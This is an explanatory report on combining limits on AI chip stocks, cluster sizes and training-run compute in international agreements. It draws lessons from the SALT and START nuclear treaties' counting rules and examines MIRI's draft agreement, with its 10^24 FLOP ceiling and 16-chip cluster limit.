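# Combining limits on AI chip stocks, clusters and training runs in international agreements

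## What can be limited: chips held, cluster size and operations per training run

Training and running modern AI systems takes very large amounts of computing ("compute"). In recent years researchers and campaign groups have proposed international agreements to limit it, but none is in force. Some proposals would cap the number of AI chips a country holds. Others would cap how many chips may work together, or how many arithmetic operations may go into one AI model, and several combine these caps. The choice of unit matters because a government that reaches its limit in one unit can often get much the same result by using more of another. Early US-Soviet nuclear treaties had this weakness because they capped missile launchers but left each side free to put more warheads on each missile. The later START treaty addressed this gap by limiting both.

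Compute attracts treaty drafters because advanced chips are physical objects that fill large, power-hungry buildings, whereas anyone can copy data and algorithms, and outsiders can rarely see who has them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists that does not state UN policy, makes this case and adds that one company, TSMC, manufactures about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips. The board says outsiders could verify, among other things, the number of chips in use, their energy consumption and their computing capability. It is much less sure about hardware that would attest to what a chip has been computing, in a form that rival states could trust. Expert estimates for such hardware range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility. On that evidence, a limit on chips is easier to check today than a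 limit on operations.

### Chips, clusters and the stages of a model's life

An AI chip is a processor that carries out huge numbers of simple multiplications and additions at once. Chip capacity is usually measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, so a chip twice as fast counts as two. A country's or company's chip stock is all the AI chips it holds, wherever they are. A cluster is a set of chips that are in one place or connected by network links fast enough for them to work on one task.

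In pre-training, the first stage of making a model, chips process a very large amount of text and other data and adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts that data well. Post-training then uses smaller, more specific data sets or reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training favours whatever scored well. A training run is any computation that produces a model or substantially changes one. Inference is the further computation that produces each answer once the model is in use.

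These stages use very different amounts of compute. The law-review article *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes post-training as using far less than pre-training. That was a fair description of models from a few years ago but is less reliable now, because developers have since put much more compute into reinforcement learning. The article's point about inference remains more accurate. One request uses very little compute compared with a training run, but a popular model answers so many that the total can exceed the training compute by several orders of magnitude. Much the same chips can do all of this work, so a count of chips does not show how much of their capacity goes into training.

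### The formula that links the units

Two abbreviations that look almost alike cause a lot of confusion here. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and a total of FLOP measures how much computing a run took. FLOP/s means operations per second and measures how fast a chip or cluster can work. If the first is the distance a car has travelled, the second is its speed. One relation ties them to the number of chips:

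**operations in a run = number of chips × effective speed per chip × time**

The calculations that follow use a chip's effective speed because no large training run reaches the advertised speed. An H100 peaks at about 10^15 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, a common format for training. But chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other, and 40 per cent of the peak is a reasonable assumption. That gives a standard rate of 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s per H100. Some proposals assume 8-bit numbers, which the H100 handles about twice as fast, and use a rate of about 10^15 FLOP/s. Either convention is defensible, but the two rates differ by a factor of 2.5, which parties could dispute if the treaty text doesn't specify a rate.

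At the standard rate of 4 × 10^14 operations per second per chip, 100,000 H100s perform 4 × 10^19 operations per second. Over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, that is about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP. At the 8-bit rate, the total for the same run would be about 8.6 × 10^26. The table shows how long runs of other sizes take at the standard rate.

| Size of run | 1,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
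|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 29 days | 2.9 days | 7 hours |
| 10^25 FLOP | 289 days | 29 days | 2.9 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | 7.9 years | 289 days | 29 days |
| 10^27 FLOP | 79 years | 7.9 years | 289 days |

The left-hand side of the formula also requires deciding where a training run begins and ends. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* points out that there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute. Most published estimates cover only the final pre-training run and leave out earlier tests and everything that comes after. The European Union's AI Act counts all the compute used to improve a model before release, including fine-tuning (post-training on task-specific data) and the generation of synthetic data (training data produced by another model). A 2024 California bill, which the governor vetoed, would have treated a model as new if its developer fine-tuned it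 with more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

These differences can determine whether a model complies. Suppose a treaty forbids runs above 10^25 FLOP, and a developer uses 9 × 10^24 on pre-training and the same again on reinforcement learning. The model would comply under the narrow rule but exceed the limit by 80 per cent under the European rule.

### What each ceiling leaves free

A ceiling is the most that a party may have or do, and there is a possible ceiling for each factor in the formula. A stock ceiling limits the total number of chips a party holds, a cluster ceiling limits how many it may join together, and a run ceiling limits the operations it may use for one training run. Some drafts set a speed ceiling, in FLOP/s, on a facility or a running AI system. At the standard rate, 1,000 H100s correspond to 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

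A limit on chip stocks alone does not prevent very large training runs. If a treaty only barred a country with 100,000 H100-equivalents from acquiring more, the country could still join all of them into one cluster and train a single model for a year. That run would reach about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, nearly four times the worked example above.

If a run ceiling of 10^25 FLOP replaced the stock ceiling, the same chips could finish a run of that size in under three days and legally complete about 126 of them in a year. The country could also buy more chips and do 1,000 runs, or use all its chips for inference. It is unclear whether 126 medium-sized models would be a good substitute for one very large one. That depends on how much a developer can carry over from one run to the next, and on whether the treaty counts a chain of runs on the same model as one run.

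A cap on cluster size limits how fast a developer can train a model. If no cluster may exceed 1,000 H100s, a run of 10^25 FLOP takes 289 days, though 100 such clusters could train 100 models of that size in the same period. Developers can train larger models by running for longer, but only up to a point. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take almost eight years, and by then better methods would probably have made most of the effort pointless. This assumes that separate clusters cannot pool their work on one model.

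A country limited to 100,000 chips, clusters of 1,000 chips and training runs of 10^25 FLOP can still perform up to 1.3 × 10^27 operations a year. The cluster and run ceilings restrict how much of that total can go into any one cluster or run, but they don't reduce it. Only the stock ceiling limits the total, and it doesn't affect how the country concentrates those operations.

The effect of a fixed limit also changes over time. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research which found that better algorithms had the same effect as doubling training compute roughly every nine months. If that pace held for three years, a developer under a fixed limit on operations per run could train a model that would have needed 16 times as much compute at the start. Fixed limits on chip stocks and cluster size loosen in the same way. Growth in the size of training runs, however, makes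 a fixed limit more restrictive. The compute used to train leading models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024. If that growth continued, a limit set at ten times the size of the largest current run would start to constrain developers in under two years.

### Limits on a stock and limits on a flow

A chip stock is the number of chips held at a given moment. A limit on deliveries of new chips per year still allows the stock to grow. For example, a country that may buy 100,000 H100-equivalents a year and retires none can add 500,000 in five years. A stock ceiling allows any amount of buying as long as enough old chips leave the count, so it needs a rule for how the owner proves that it has destroyed or sold them.

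Today's limits on compute are export controls, which one country imposes unilaterally on another and which restrict flows of chips and computing power rather than stocks. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that the H200 is the most advanced Nvidia chip Chinese buyers can obtain under a US licence, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened the rules further and extended them to overseas data centres where Chinese firms rent computing power.

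Rented chips also matter for treaties. A company can train a model on chips it does not own, in a country where it is not based, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board identifies renting in another jurisdiction as a way around checks that depend on tracing shipments or locating chips. Negotiators setting a stock ceiling therefore have to decide whether a rented chip counts against its owner, its host country or its user. If it counted only against the owner, a country at its ceiling could still use more chips by renting them.

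### Ceilings and monitoring thresholds

Many numbers in AI law that look like ceilings are monitoring thresholds, which a developer may exceed if it declares the activity, obtains a licence for it or admits inspectors. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The 100-day run in the worked example would use 35 times that amount and still be legal, provided the developer met the resulting duties, such as evaluating the model and reporting serious incidents. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump later revoked, also set a monitoring threshold.

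*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* defends thresholds by arguing that compute is a rough guide to danger. Compute tracks a model's general ability fairly well and its specific risks poorly, so a high number is a good reason to examine a model more closely but a weak reason to forbid it. This argument also has some force against ceilings, though a treaty between rivals has less room for case-by-case judgment than a domestic regulator does. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, expressed a similar preference on 30 November 2026. He said he would rather have regulators block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety than cap computing power, but he proposed no values for those thresholds. Compute has the advantage that a developer can estimate it before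 training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do.

A treaty can set a reporting threshold below the ceiling to give inspectors early warning. Suppose developers must declare any training run above 10^24 FLOP and may not exceed 10^25. A cluster of 10,000 H100s reaches the threshold after 2.9 days and the ceiling after 29, so inspectors who notice the run at the threshold have 26 days to act. With 100,000 chips, they have two and a half days. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a scheme that would give earlier warning, in which developers would notify their government or an international body before a large run, and companies that rent out computing power would check for that notice before granting access.

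The US Congress is negotiating whether to include closer tracking of Nvidia chips sold abroad and tighter export restrictions in this year's defence bill, according to The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'*. The tracking would only monitor chips, and the export restrictions would limit what foreign buyers can get but not what American companies hold. The companies that signed the White House's voluntary AI accord have promised internal safety teams and external auditors by the end of December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), but neither measure would limit their chip stocks.

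### Where governments stand in December 2026

No public account of the talks between the United States and China indicates that they are negotiating compute limits. In September 2026 the two governments set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for AI incidents, according to statements from both sides quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The channel was not yet working in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI). Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November and, by Bessent's account, agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* adds that this understanding is not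 in any written statement from the talks. The governments set the next round of the AI dialogue for 27 November, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a Chinese commentary that drew on people close to the negotiations, 玉渊谭天 expected the round to cover the grading of AI risks, the rules for reporting incidents and a wider role for other countries, but did not list compute. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Trump declared his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" at the Shenzhen summit.

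## How START combined limits on launchers and warheads

The United States and the Soviet Union spent two decades working out how to limit both launchers and warheads in their long-range nuclear arsenals. Launchers are the silos, submarine tubes and vehicles that fire missiles, and warheads are the nuclear explosives the missiles carry. Negotiators began with launchers because satellites could photograph a silo but couldn't show how many warheads were on the missile inside it.

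### SALT I froze launchers and left warheads free

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) led to the first limit, the *Interim Agreement*, in May 1972. The United States and the Soviet Union promised not to start building more fixed launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles. They also capped American submarine launchers at 710 and Soviet ones at 950. The freeze on land-based launchers left 1,054 American silos and 1,618 Soviet ones, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*. Each side could still modernise and replace its missiles, and the agreement did not limit how many warheads a missile carried.

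American engineers had by then built missiles that could carry several warheads and send each to a different target. The usual name for these warheads is MIRVs (multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles). The first American land-based missile to carry them, the Minuteman III, entered service in 1970 with up to three warheads, and by July 1975 there were 550 of them in existing silos. Norris, Arkin and Cochran, in *US-USSR Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces 1946-1987*, estimated the forces of both sides year by year. Adding their figures for land-based and submarine missiles gives these totals:

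| End of year | US launchers | US warheads | Soviet launchers | Soviet warheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 1,710 | 1,700 | 1,274 | 1,247 |
| 1972 | 1,710 | 4,028 | 2,050 | 2,005 |
| 1975 | 1,710 | 6,112 | 2,358 | 2,649 |
| 1979 | 1,710 | 7,232 | 2,391 | 6,003 |

Between 1972 and 1979 the United States added 3,204 missile warheads without adding a launcher. The Soviet Union tripled its warheads while its launchers grew by 17 per cent. The agreement permitted the additional launchers because it let both sides finish those already under construction. These figures are outside estimates, and the Soviet ones are less certain. The Pentagon's published totals do not match the table because they also cover bomber weapons, but they too rose between mid-1972 and January 1979, from 5,700 to 9,200 for the United States and from 2,500 to 5,000 for the Soviet Union.

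The evidence does not establish that the freeze caused this growth. The number of American launchers had not changed since 1967, and the United States was already fitting MIRVs two years before the agreement was signed, partly to get past missile defences. But substituting warheads for launchers was also deliberate policy. Henry Kissinger, who ran the negotiations for President Nixon, later called MIRVs "our counterweight to the growing Soviet numbers" in his memoirs (quoted in Arms Control Wonk, 2016). Whatever the cause of the growth, the ceiling on launchers, which both sides largely kept to, did almost nothing to hold down the number of warheads.

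### SALT II put sublimits inside the launcher total

The second agreement, the *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979), or SALT II, still counted launchers but treated some as more dangerous than others. Its ceilings fitted inside one another:

- 2,400 launchers and heavy bombers in all, falling to 2,250 from January 1981
- within that total, 1,320 launchers of MIRVed missiles and bombers equipped for long-range cruise missiles
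- within the 1,320, 1,200 launchers of MIRVed missiles
- within the 1,200, 820 launchers of MIRVed missiles on land

(The second and third ceilings also covered MIRVed ballistic missiles launched from aircraft.)

Nested limits let a party substitute in one direction only. A government that wanted fewer land-based MIRVed missiles could use the spare allowance for submarine missiles or cruise-missile bombers, but it could not use spare bomber allowance to exceed 820 launchers for land-based MIRVed missiles. The sublimits therefore pushed both sides away from accurate land-based missiles with many warheads. Each side feared the other might use these missiles to destroy its silos in a first strike.

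SALT II limited warheads indirectly, by capping how many each type of missile could carry. Neither side could fit an existing type of land-based missile with more warheads than it had already carried in a flight test. The cap was ten for the Soviet RS-20, which Americans called the SS-18, and six for the RS-18. The United States had tested the Minuteman III with seven warheads but deployed it with no more than three, and it agreed in the treaty to keep to three. No submarine missile could carry more than fourteen.

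Other clauses closed off less obvious ways around the limits. Neither side could make the individual warheads on an existing MIRVed missile lighter than those it had tested, since lighter warheads might have made room for more of them. The two sides also couldn't keep spare missiles at launch sites or build equipment for reloading silos quickly, because a silo that can fire twice can launch as many missiles as two silos. Once a side had tested a type of launcher with a MIRVed missile, every launcher of that type counted as MIRVed, whatever it held. The negotiators even agreed to count every silo in two Soviet missile fields, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, towards the MIRV ceilings.

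The US Senate never approved SALT II, though both governments said for some years that they would respect its main limits. The treaty's ceiling of 1,200 launchers for MIRVed missiles was well above what the Soviet Union had. The Soviet delegation's data for June 1979, in a copy from the Federation of American Scientists (1979), listed 752 such launchers, 608 on land and 144 on submarines, so the Soviet Union could have added 448 more. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), a study of the Soviet build-up, rightly calls MIRVs "only moderately limited" by SALT II.

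### START I limited both at once

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991, now called START I, was the first of these agreements to limit warheads as well as launchers. The treaty text, in the US State Department's *START Treaty*, sets two main ceilings and several sublimits. *Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty I (START I)* also gives the limit on throw-weight, roughly the weight of warheads and associated equipment that a missile can send towards its targets. The parties had seven years from the treaty's entry into force to reach these levels.

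| START I limit for each side | Substitution it blocked |
|---|---|
| 1,600 deployed missiles and heavy bombers | Spreading the permitted warheads over ever more launchers, each with room for extra warheads later |
| 6,000 counted warheads | Putting more warheads on a fixed number of launchers, as both sides did after SALT I |
| 4,900 of these on ballistic missiles | Moving the bombers' share of warheads to missiles, which arrive much faster |
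| 1,540 of these on heavy land-based missiles, with no more than 154 such missiles | Concentrating warheads on the largest missiles |
| 1,100 of these on mobile land-based missiles | Moving warheads from silos to vehicles that satellites can lose track of |
| 3,600 metric tons of throw-weight on missiles | Keeping missiles with spare lifting power, ready to take more or heavier warheads |

START I limited each party to 1,600 delivery vehicles and 6,000 warheads, and each limit depended on the other. With only the launcher limit, a party could have put ten warheads on every delivery vehicle, for a total of 16,000, or 10,000 more than the treaty allowed. A party bound only by the warhead limit could have built 6,000 missiles with one warhead each. If those missiles had room for more, it could have doubled its warheads soon after leaving the treaty by adding one to each missile. Launchers were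 also objects that inspectors could see and count.

The sublimits worked in one direction, as they had in SALT II. A party could use its whole warhead allowance for bombers but not for missiles. If it used all 4,900 missile warheads, the remaining 1,100 could only go on bombers.

The limit on heavy missiles fell almost entirely on the Soviet Union, because its SS-18 was the only heavy missile in service. At ten warheads each, 154 SS-18s would exactly reach the limit of 1,540 warheads. The Federation of American Scientists' *START* (1991) notes a side letter in which the Soviet government agreed to eliminate 22 SS-18 launchers a year for seven years, for a total of 154, half of the 308 it had. The Soviet Union made this concession to address a particular American worry, and a general formula would not have produced it.

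### Why 6,000 counted warheads could mean 8,000 real ones

START's limit of 6,000 applied to warheads "attributed" to missiles and bombers under agreed counting rules. The parties assigned a number of warheads to each type of missile, which could overstate an arsenal if some missiles carried fewer. In *US-USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces 1945-1996*, Norris and Cochran (1997) thought it unlikely that every Soviet missile carried its maximum load, but they used the maximum or the treaty number because even American intelligence did not know the actual loads.

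For bombers, by contrast, the counting rules understated the number of warheads, as the negotiators intended. Under Article III, each of up to 150 American bombers equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads, although it could carry twenty. A bomber that carried only bombs and short-range missiles counted as one warhead. Norris and Cochran estimated that American bombers on alert carried an average of about 22 nuclear weapons.

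Suppose a country has used its full allowance of 4,900 missile warheads and owns 150 bombers. Of these, 100 are equipped for long-range cruise missiles, and the other 50 each carry the average load of 22 weapons.

| Part of the force | Counted warheads | Possible real load |
|---|---|---|
| Ballistic missiles | 4,900 | 4,900 |
| 100 bombers with long-range cruise missiles | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 50 other bombers | 50 | 1,100 |
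| Total | 5,950 | 8,000 |

The country complies with the 6,000-warhead limit although its forces can carry a third more. The usual justification is that bombers are poor weapons for a surprise attack, because they take hours to reach their targets, have to get past air defences and can turn back. Negotiators were willing to let both sides have more bombers if the alternative was more missiles.

A discount like this is justified only while the reason for it holds. If bombers had become fast and hard to detect, the 50 that each counted as one warhead would have been the treaty's largest loophole. Proposals to count AI chips designed for inference at less than their full capacity raise the same issue.

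### New START and the problem of empty launchers

New START, which took effect in February 2011, dropped the sublimits and cut the totals. The Council of American Ambassadors' *Key Facts About the New START Treaty* gives a ceiling of 1,550 warheads and stresses that each side could decide how to structure its forces. NTD's *US–Russia New START Treaty Expires, Ending Binding Limits on Strategic Nuclear Arms* (2026) gives the other two limits as 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers whether deployed or not.

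The Council of American Ambassadors correctly says that New START's warhead limit is 74 per cent lower than START I's, but the two treaties counted warheads differently. START I assigned a set number of warheads to each type of missile, while New START counted the warheads actually on deployed missiles. New START also counted each nuclear bomber as one warhead, even if it carried cruise missiles. Sixty bombers with room for twenty weapons each would have added only 60 to the total, although they could carry 1,200.

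The limit of 800 was meant to restrict breakout, a party's sudden expansion of its forces after it decides to leave or break a treaty. An empty silo would not count towards the limits of 1,550 warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, but a government with stored missiles could fill it far sooner than it could dig a new one. Under the 800 limit, a country with 700 deployed missiles and bombers could keep at most 100 more launchers or bombers in reserve. If all 100 were launchers and each took a missile with eight warheads, the country could add 800 warheads to the permitted 1,550. With 400 empty launchers, it could have added 3,200.

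New START's limit of 800 launchers and bombers closed only one of the two quick routes to a larger arsenal. It would not have stopped either government from adding stored warheads, which the treaty did not limit, to missiles already in their silos. A force with 1,550 warheads on 700 delivery vehicles has an average of only 2.2 on each, and many of the missiles could have carried more.

AI chips in a warehouse are much like empty launchers. They aren't part of a cluster or used in a training run, but their owner could install them within months. A stock ceiling covers them, unlike a cluster ceiling. SALT II's totals had already included weapons "in reserve, in storage, or mothballed".

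New START expired on 5 February 2026. The United States had not answered a Russian offer to keep observing the main limits informally (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). The expiry removed all caps on the two largest nuclear arsenals for the first time in more than half a century, according to the Associated Press (2026, *The last US-Russia nuclear pact expires*). President Trump then called for a new treaty (Sasipornkarn, 2026, *Trump says new nuclear treaty needed to replace New START*).

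The treaty's last years show the risk of relying on numerical limits without inspections. The *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia* confirms that Russia suspended its participation while promising to stay within the limits. Inspections had already stopped. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, the United States could conclude only, in its compliance report for 2024, that Russia was probably close to the warhead limit and "may have exceeded" it by a small number for part of the year. A small excess over a limit of 1,550 warheads hardly matters militarily, but a single training run far above the limit on training runs might matter a great deal.

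### The opposite mistake: the cruiser race of the 1920s

SALT I limited the number of launchers but not how many warheads each could carry. Fifty years earlier, the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty had the opposite flaw in its rules for cruisers, the middle-sized warships of the period. It capped the combined tonnage of each navy's battleships and aircraft carriers, but it limited cruisers only to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns, without restricting their number. The main naval powers, which could no longer compete in battleships, began building cruisers at or close to the maximum size. A conference in Geneva in 1927 failed to agree on totals. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 set maximums of 15 heavy cruisers for Britain, 12 for Japan and 18 for the United States. Similarly, an AI treaty that limited clusters to 1,000 chips, but not the number of clusters, would encourage countries to build many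 clusters at or near that limit.

### How far AI chips resemble launchers

Chips are like launchers in the ways that matter for counting. They are durable and expensive, only a few factories can make them, and an inspector with access to a building can count the ones inside. They are also reusable, since a chip can start a new training run the day the last one ends, much as a silo can fire again if a spare missile is nearby.

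The comparison between warheads and training runs is weaker. A warhead stays on its missile until someone removes it, so an inspector who arrives a year late can still count it. But a large cluster may finish a training run in days, and its chips may be doing something else by the time an inspector arrives. Checking a limit on training runs therefore requires either monitoring during the run or records that the developer cannot falsify.

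Violations are also harder to undo. A country with too many warheads can dismantle some in front of witnesses, but a country that has completed a forbidden training run can't prove that it has deleted every copy of the model's weights. For the same reason, an AI treaty could not easily reduce the number of dangerous models already in existence the way START I reduced existing weapons. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) accept this for existing models in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Many models above their proposed limit have publicly available weights, so the draft restricts further training of such models but does not try to stop people from using them.

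A missile can also lift only a limited weight. The highest number of warheads on any missile type in SALT II was fourteen, and negotiators could calculate a worst case by multiplying launchers by maximum load. Chips have no such maximum, because the amount of computation they can do depends on how long they run.

Negotiators could get around this by borrowing START's idea of attributed numbers. They would assign each cluster the largest training run it could complete in a fixed period, whether or not it was training anything. At the standard rate, a cluster of 10,000 H100s would count as 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP over 100 days. Inspectors could check that figure by counting chips, without knowing what the chips had been doing. Companies that use their chips mainly for inference would object, because the figure would greatly overstate how much training they do. The American undertaking on the Minuteman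 III suggests that governments could handle such objections by agreeing on a lower number for a particular facility in exchange for a specific promise about how its owner will use it.

The analogy with START fails most seriously because AI chips have widespread commercial uses. Limits on missile silos restricted the armed forces and almost nobody else, and two governments controlled every launcher. Companies own most AI chips, rent them to one another across borders and use them to serve paying customers. A ceiling on chip stocks would restrict this business as well as dangerous training, so it would face opponents that START never had. A ceiling on training runs would avoid most of these commercial restrictions but lose the ease of counting that makes the nuclear precedent attractive.

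A warhead in 2001 was also about as destructive as it had been in 1991, so a limit of 6,000 warheads meant much the same thing throughout. A fixed limit on training runs would weaken much faster as algorithms improved. SALT II partly addressed technical change by restricting new designs. Each side could test and deploy only one new type of land-based missile, and a missile counted as new if its length, diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight differed by more than 5 per cent from an existing type's. An equivalent rule for AI chips would have to hold back a commercial industry that releases faster products every year or two.

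### What AI proposals have borrowed from START

The MIRI draft cites START I as a precedent in several places, nearly all of them about reductions and verification. It supports setting its training limit below the level of some existing models by noting that the treaty required each side to phase out more than 4,000 warheads. It bases its register of chip clusters on the treaty's exchange of coordinates and site diagrams for declared weapons, and its inspections on the hundreds carried out in START I's first few years.

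START I prohibited intercontinental missiles at space-launch sites, where similar civilian rockets would have complicated the count. Scher and colleagues cite this as a precedent for their draft's rule that AI chips be kept in declared data centres, apart from other computers. They also cite the sharing of telemetry, the data a missile transmits during a test flight, as a model for giving inspectors information about what chips are doing.

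None of these passages draws on START I's nested sublimits. The MIRI draft combines a limit on training runs with a limit on the size of unmonitored clusters, but it justifies the pairing by how long an illegal run would take on a small cluster. The provision closest to New START's limit of 800 is optional and would allow the treaty's governing council to cap annual chip production, so that a country could not build up a stockpile and then withdraw. The cap would not limit the chips a country already held when it joined.

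Scher and colleagues say precedent can show that governments are able to carry out a measure, but not that the measure will achieve its purpose. For example, SALT I limited launchers, which both sides could count, but the number of warheads still rose by thousands.

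## The case for a low run ceiling backed by small unmonitored clusters

The MIRI draft is meant to prevent artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would justify halting progress towards such a system, possibly for decades. They would rather limit abilities than compute, but nobody can test a dangerous model's abilities until it already exists. So the draft puts a low ceiling on training runs and keeps unmonitored clusters small enough that exceeding the ceiling in secret would take years.

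MIRI published the draft in November 2025, and Scher and colleagues presented its main argument at a conference on safe and ethical AI in 2026. They describe the numbers as guesses that negotiators would need to revise, and acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement.

### What the draft bans, monitors and permits

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training run above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
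| Post-training run above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Needs approval in advance, then monitoring |
| Training run below 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Cluster above 16 H100-equivalents | Only in a declared facility open to inspectors |

The last rule is a monitoring threshold. Clusters outside declared facilities may have at most 16 H100-equivalents, but a company may still operate 100,000 chips in one building if it declares the building and inspectors can check what the chips are doing.

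The lower ceiling on post-training is mainly meant for existing models, which people could keep using but not improve substantially. Both ceilings apply to each run separately, and the draft's definitions include no rule for adding up successive runs on the same model. Inspectors could refuse later runs, at least where each is large enough to need approval.

For a run in the monitored range, the developer would send its code, its data and an estimate of the number of operations to the Coalition Technical Body, the agency that would administer the agreement. Training could begin only after an American and a Chinese inspector, both present in person, had approved it in writing. The agency could ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities. It could also make exceptions for areas such as medicine and self-driving vehicles, including for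 runs above 10^24 FLOP.

The draft also sets a rule for counting operations at different precisions, which uses either the number actually performed or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. A developer who performs 10^24 operations on 8-bit numbers has therefore used the full allowance, even though that work is equivalent to only about half as many 16-bit operations. Without this rule, developers could have nearly doubled their allowance by switching formats.

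### Why the limit is 16 chips

Scher and colleagues chose the cluster size by calculating how long a secret run would take. They assume the run uses 8-bit numbers and half of an H100's peak speed, or about 10^15 FLOP/s per chip. Sixteen chips would perform about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s, enough to reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and 10^24 FLOP in about two years. The table applies the same assumptions to other cluster sizes and to the post-training ceiling.

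| H100s in the cluster | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^23 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 15 days | 146 days | 4 years |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 73 days | 2 years |
| 64 | 1.8 days | 18 days | 183 days |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 1.2 days | 12 days |
| 100,000 | 1.7 minutes | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours |

These assumptions deliberately favour the cheat. At the slower standard rate, the same 16 H100s would need 18 days to reach the monitoring threshold and almost five years to reach the ban threshold.

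A two-year run would be hard to keep secret and probably not worth the trouble. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* calls it "unprecedentedly long" and suggests someone might detect it. The monitoring threshold is much easier to exceed secretly, since an undeclared cluster could do so in a week. Scher and colleagues accept this because models trained with 10^22 FLOP have so far appeared harmless.

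The post-training ceiling falls between the two. Sixteen chips could exceed it after 73 days, about as long as many legitimate projects take. The largest models would be difficult to train on so few chips, but for smaller models this ceiling depends much more on inspectors finding the cluster.

The draft also has to avoid affecting ordinary computer users. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in mid-2025, and few individuals own that many. MIRI's *Summary* compares a cluster of that size to one at a well-funded university laboratory. Some academic groups would therefore have to move their chips into a declared facility and use them remotely, as many researchers already do with rented computing, but the draft would let them keep ownership.

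### What counts as one cluster

A limit of 16 chips would achieve little if an owner could divide a large cluster into small ones on paper. The draft treats chips as one cluster if they meet any of three conditions:

- they are in the same place
- the total bandwidth between the separate machines is more than 25 gigabits per second
- a network links them so that they can work on a task together, whatever its speed

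The bandwidth figure is higher than the speed of internet connections outside data centres, so two people with powerful computers at home would not accidentally form a cluster. The third condition covers people who deliberately join their chips over a slower connection. It is harder to enforce than the other two, because an inspector can count chips and measure bandwidth but may need records or a witness to establish what the chips were doing together.

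Two servers with eight H100s each are exactly at the limit. Adding a third server in the same building would exceed it, and the draft gives these three servers as an example of a cluster that must be in a declared facility.

The current text also counts accelerator memory, the fast memory attached to AI chips. A set of chips now needs monitoring if it has either more computing speed or more memory than 16 H100s, which have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total. For chips as fast as an H100 but with twice the memory, the limit would be eight chips. Counting memory makes it harder to spread one training run over many small holdings. The draft's appendix on locating chips still uses the earlier definition, which counted only speed.

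Owners could keep smaller sets of chips outside declared facilities, but they could not combine them into a larger cluster or rotate them between sites to defeat monitoring. When the agreement takes effect, an owner of 20 H100s could not split them into two groups of ten to avoid declaring them. Governments would have 120 days to find all the larger clusters, move them into declared facilities and submit a register of their chips, which they would then update at least every 90 days.

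Later movements would need 14 days' notice and the agency's approval. Broken and surplus chips would count as working ones until the agency certified their destruction, so an owner could not remove chips from the register by claiming they had failed. The rules for individual chips would be looser, and governments would only need to make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales and notice when someone is assembling a cluster. Scher and colleagues considered registering every chip, but they expect few powerful chips to remain unaccounted for once governments have listed the larger clusters.

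### Changing the limits in an emergency

If inaction would pose a security risk, the head of the technical agency could immediately change the training limits, the cluster size or the boundaries of restricted research. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. The Council would initially consist of the United States and China and would decide by consensus, so either government could end an emergency restriction by refusing to extend it.

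This procedure suits training limits better than cluster limits. If the agency discovered that a new method made runs of 10^24 FLOP dangerous, it could lower the ceiling to 10^23 the same day, and inspectors already at declared facilities could enforce it. Lowering the cluster limit from 16 chips to eight would mean finding and moving thousands of clusters that owners had not needed to declare. The draft allows 120 days for the first round of that work, so an emergency change would expire long before governments had carried it out.

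The agency could get some of its warning by testing models from the monitored runs. If developers were getting more ability from the same amount of training, it could propose lower limits. It would learn less from runs below 10^22 FLOP, which nobody would have to report.

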